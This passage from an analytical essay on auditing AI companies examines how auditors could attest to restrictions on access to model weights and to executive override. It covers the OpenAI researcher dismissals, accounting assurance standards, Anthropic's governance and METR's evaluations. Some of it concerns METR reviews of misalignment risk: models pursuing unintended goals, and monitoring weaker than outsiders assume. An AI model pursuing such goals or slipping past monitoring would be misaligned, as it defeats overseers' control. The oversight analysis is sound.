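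OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not disclose the specifics or link the dismissals to METR, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

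OpenAI reportedly fired the researchers after checking their personal phones. According to Constantin, it found they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

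The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the reason she was given was her access to the executive's email. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

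In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues add that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was writing its policies as the work went on. They say Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and they say he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They fear that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

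Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has published no evidence of specific violations, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. The disappearing messages fit either account, since people use them both to hide leaks and as an ordinary precaution. Their deletion also removed evidence that might have settled the question.

The effect on other employees matters to an auditor even if OpenAI was justified. An engineer deciding how frankly to answer an evaluator now knows that the company's main technical contact for METR lost his job, and that he says it was because of how he talked to METR. The engineer doesn't know exactly what the contact did wrong, so he or she can't be sure of avoiding it. Nobody has measured whether staff have become more guarded, so the claim of a chilling effect rests on the three researchers' judgment. The effect is plausible, but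 it would be hard for an auditor to detect because frightened employees may give the same short answers as employees with nothing to report.

Clearer terms in the audit contract could reduce the problem. They could release staff from confidentiality towards the auditor, name the secure channels staff should use, and require the company to keep the messages. They could also require the company to tell the auditor and the board before dismissing anyone the auditor had interviewed, and to give the reason in writing. Anthropic did part of this when it allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed on 12 September 2026 to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Such access would let an evaluator see much more without relying on a single contact, but the company's leaders could still withdraw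 it unless a contract or law prevented them.

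## What an auditor could truthfully attest

After examining an AI company's privileged-access events, emergency accounts and computing hours, an auditor has to decide what to write in the report. Accountants already have standards for such reports. The IAASB's ISAE 3000 covers assurance on almost anything other than past financial information, from carbon emissions to security controls, and the AICPA has similar attestation standards for the United States.

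### How an attestation engagement works

Management usually starts with a claim, such as "only people approved under our weights policy could read the model weights in 2027". The auditor then needs criteria for judging it. "Our models are secure" is too vague, because two competent auditors could look at the same evidence and disagree. For the weights policy, the criteria might define what counts as access, who may approve it and how soon it must end. An auditor who has no suitable criteria, or does not expect to get enough evidence, should decline the work.

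An auditor can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the claim is right in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that nothing came to light to suggest the claim is materially wrong. The AICPA does not let accountants give limited assurance on internal control, so an American accountant would have to do the full examination, or carry out an agreed list of procedures and report the findings without an opinion.

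Before signing, the auditor asks management for written representations, a letter confirming that management stands by the claim and has handed over everything relevant. Under ISAE 3000, the letter cannot replace other evidence that the auditor could reasonably expect to obtain. If management refuses to sign, or the auditor doubts management's honesty, the auditor has to reconsider the rest of the evidence and may decline to give an opinion. The letter is particularly weak evidence about override, as WorldCom's assurances to Andersen showed. An auditor of model access could also ask for letters from the administrators who grant access and the director who receives reports of exceptions.

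The report also describes any significant inherent limitations. In reports on controls, this is usually a stock warning like the one in the PCAOB's model report. It doesn't tell the reader whether the chief executive could override the particular controls being examined. A useful report on model access would name that possibility and explain what the auditor did about it.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates

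AI companies already buy two kinds of outside assurance on security. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives an opinion on a service provider's controls over security and, if the provider chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

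Management describes the system and sets its boundary. A company could therefore get a favourable report on the product its customers use while leaving out the clusters where researchers run unreleased models.

SOC 2 addresses override by executives only indirectly. Its criteria are partly based on COSO's framework, so the auditor considers whether the board is independent of management and whether the company accounts for fraud when it assesses risks. The auditor also tests how the company grants and removes access. But no criterion requires the auditor to establish whether a chief executive could order an administrator to grant access, and the AICPA's model report lists the circumvention of controls as an inherent limitation.

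A certification body issues an ISO 27001 certificate to confirm that a company's system for managing information security meets that international standard. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance visit each year. The company chooses the scope and explains which of 93 reference controls it applies. These controls include separation of duties, restrictions on privileged access, and logging. The accompanying guidance, ISO 27002, advises companies to consider the possibility of collusion and to prevent privileged users from deleting logs of their own activity.

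That advice would help against a rogue administrator but less against a chief executive, because ISO 27001 makes top management responsible for the whole system, including its policy and regular reviews. The certificate is also not an opinion that every control worked all year.

Gomez and colleagues note that AI developers typically disclose these certifications on their websites. They found little evidence that outside assurance also covers company-wide governance or whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks.

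### What Anthropic's stock market listing adds

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so it will eventually need an audit of its internal control over financial reporting. Under the SEC's rules, a newly public company can leave both management's assessment and the auditor's opinion out of its first annual report. If Anthropic's financial year ends in December, both would first appear in its report on 2027, due around the end of February 2028.

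Some companies never need the auditor's opinion, or can put it off for years. Emerging growth companies are exempt for up to five years, but Anthropic left the box for that status blank on its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its revenue is far above the $1.235 billion limit. It did tick "non-accelerated filer", another exempt category. Anthropic should lose that exemption by the end of 2027, when it will have been filing reports for more than a year, unless the SEC changes its categories first.

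The audit will cover financial reporting, although part of the SEC's definition of internal control over that reporting comes close to covering model access. It includes controls to prevent or promptly detect any unauthorised acquisition, use or disposal of a company's assets that could materially affect the financial statements. Model weights are valuable, but companies generally expense research spending, so somebody could copy a model without making any figure in the accounts wrong.

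In 2024 a federal judge in New York rejected a broader reading of a related law. The SEC had accused the software company SolarWinds of failing to maintain internal accounting controls, arguing that weak cybersecurity had left its source code and other key assets exposed. The judge dismissed that claim because the law concerns financial accounting. Even if it covered source code, the law would be a poor restraint on executives, because it requires companies to allow only the access that management has authorised.

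The listing documents are more useful for working out who could stop an executive. Anthropic's seven co-founders, including its chief executive, control a company that will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, and the founders' votes do not count in those elections. It would therefore be better to send reports about a founder's access to a director chosen by the Trust than to one the founders can replace.

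### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors of AI companies need a way to tell readers how much deception their work could have withstood. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Access and methods | Ability to detect deception | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly examines particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | Unlikely to detect deliberate deception | The best of existing practice |
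| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Unlikely to detect deliberate deception | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of systems and processes | Would catch most concealment | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Assumes that the company may be trying to cheat | Would rule out material deception | Not yet feasible |

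Management override is a form of deliberate deception, so an auditor would need at least AAL-3 to say much about a chief executive who was hiding something. An AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit could still find careless exceptions and missing controls.

Outside testing of AI models was limited in 2026. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three levels of access for such tests, the deepest of which includes a model's internal workings. Even an evaluator with that much access might know nothing about who else was using the model.

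Access has since improved a good deal. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside their companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

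EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six METR evaluators equipment and office space, and kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

This sort of access seems to meet much of what AAL-2 requires. It falls well short of AAL-4, because evaluators who use the company's own tools depend on those tools to show them everything.

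It is also expensive. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, another of its embedded evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). That money covers tests of models and safeguards, so the figure is not an estimate of what an audit of access restrictions would cost.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

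METR's recent reviews show how an outside assessor can reach a conclusion while disclosing gaps in the evidence. They are specialist reviews, not attestations under accounting standards. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

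Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

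An auditor could agree with a company's conclusion about model access but reject its reasons. For example, if no executive misused a model all year, a careful auditor would report whether the controls prevented misuse.

METR had much more access for two assessments it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

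More access did not mean that the public could see more of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Similarly, readers of a financial audit never see the auditor's files, but they can at least look up the standards the auditor had to follow.

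These reviews cover the risks from AI models and do not establish what executives could do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer when it claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. To attest to anything similar about the company's leaders, an auditor would have to find out who could train a deliberately misaligned model and who would notice if they did.

### Four sentences an auditor could sign

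A company might claim that its restrictions exist, that they operated over a period, that it recorded and reported every exception, or that its leaders cannot bypass them. The invented company from the last section, where someone switched off logging one night in March, can serve as an example of how an auditor might word an opinion on each claim. Assume it has 14 systems that can store or run its most capable models.

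#### The restrictions exist

> In our opinion, the restrictions described in Appendix A were suitably designed and in place, in all material respects, on the 14 systems in Appendix B on 31 December 2027.

An auditor could sign this attestation today, since it resembles a Type 1 SOC 2 opinion. The auditor should inspect the settings directly instead of accepting screenshots, and compare the list of systems with the company's chip purchases. Appendix A also has to state who is exempt from the rule, including the chief executive if that account is exempt.

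#### The restrictions operated over a period

> In our opinion, the restrictions in Appendix A operated effectively on these systems throughout 2027, in all material respects, except on Cluster 3 from 23:10 on 14 March to 01:40 on 15 March, when logging was off and we could not determine how anyone used the model weights.

This is a qualified opinion, which is favourable apart from a stated problem. If there had been many such gaps, the auditor would have had to give an adverse opinion or none.

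The criteria must specify how many failures are material. If one unapproved grant of access to the weights is material, sampling will not support the opinion. If one of 300 requests was granted without approval, a random sample of 60 has only a 20% chance of including it, so the auditor should examine all 300. The criteria should also require each approver to have decided freely. The auditor would have to interview the approvers to test this, and some might lie.

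#### Every exception was recorded and reported

> In our opinion, the exceptions register contains, in all material respects, every exception in 2027 that left a record in the log held by the outside custodian, and the company reported each one to the named director within two working days. We give no opinion on exceptions that left no record in that log.

The last sentence makes the opinion much weaker than the company's claim, but without it the auditor would be vouching for events that nobody could check. The opinion also depends on a tamper-evident log and on the company's leaders controlling neither the custodian nor the director.

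Reconciling computing hours with approved work would strengthen the opinion against an unrecorded training run, but not against an unrecorded copy of the weights.

#### Leaders cannot bypass the restrictions

> From 1 to 12 November 2027, we tested the six routes in Appendix C on the 14 systems, using the permissions of the five executives named there. No test gave access to the weights without the required approvals. We did not test other routes, and we give no opinion on what these executives could do with other people's help or on other dates.

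An auditor could truthfully report its tests without giving an opinion that leaders cannot bypass the restrictions. To give that opinion honestly, the auditor would need to know every possible way to bypass them, including ways nobody has thought of. The auditor could test an executive's permission to change a setting, but not a software flaw that only the executive knows about. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who did not expect to find enough evidence for that opinion should decline the engagement to provide it.

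The number of possible accomplices also makes the broader claim hard to test. Testing five executives acting alone, across six routes and 14 systems, requires 420 tests. If each executive could recruit any one of 40 administrators, the 200 possible pairs would require 16,800 tests. If each could recruit any two, the number of tests would rise to 327,600. Software could check the formal permissions of all these groups, but it could not determine which administrators would obey an improper order.

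With the board's permission, the auditor could stage a test in which the chief executive phones an administrator late one evening and demands immediate access to the model. A refusal would be good evidence only about that administrator on that night. The same administrator might give in to a real demand backed by a threat of dismissal, and the chief executive could appoint a more obedient administrator the next morning.

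The dates are necessary because a company can change its systems as soon as the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. The company could agree to withdraw the November statement, and to tell readers it had done so, if it changed the approvers, the logging or the list of systems.

### The dispute over false comfort

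Critics of such reports worry that readers will remember the favourable part and forget the conditions. A company could truthfully advertise that an independent auditor had tested its leaders' access, and many people would conclude that its leaders could not misuse its models. Politicians might then see less need for a regulator with the power to demand records. A report that replaced a stronger check could leave the public worse off than no report.

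SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

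Another problem, as Stanciuc points out, is that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. There are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

METR's record is some evidence against the charge that a friendly evaluator will simply approve. Besides criticising the August report, METR (2026) did not think that Anthropic's February report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. SE Gyges also wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's new access. But an evaluator can criticise a weak argument and still lack the power to investigate an executive who refuses to cooperate, so the objection about revocable authority seems stronger to me than the one about friendship.

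Defenders of limited reports can argue that a company has to strengthen its controls to earn one. An executive who now needs only one administrator's help to override the restrictions might need help from four people after the company adds an approver who answers to the board, an outside log custodian and a cloud provider's meter. If each person independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that everyone needed agrees falls from 50% to about 6%. If each accomplice also has a 10% chance of later telling someone, the chance that the override succeeds and stays secret falls from 45% to about 4%.

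The benefit is smaller if the same loyalty or fear affects everyone. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the executive has enough influence to make all four comply, and that otherwise they decide independently as before. The chance of getting the necessary help then falls only from 65% to 34%.

These gains come from the controls, which a company could adopt without an audit. But a company that expects an auditor to return every year has a reason to keep them, and an executive who removes one has to explain the change to an outsider.

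How much false comfort a report creates depends partly on how the company may use it. The audit contract could require the company to publish the full opinion, which would list both tested and untested routes, and let the auditor publicly correct any advertisement that leaves out the untested ones.
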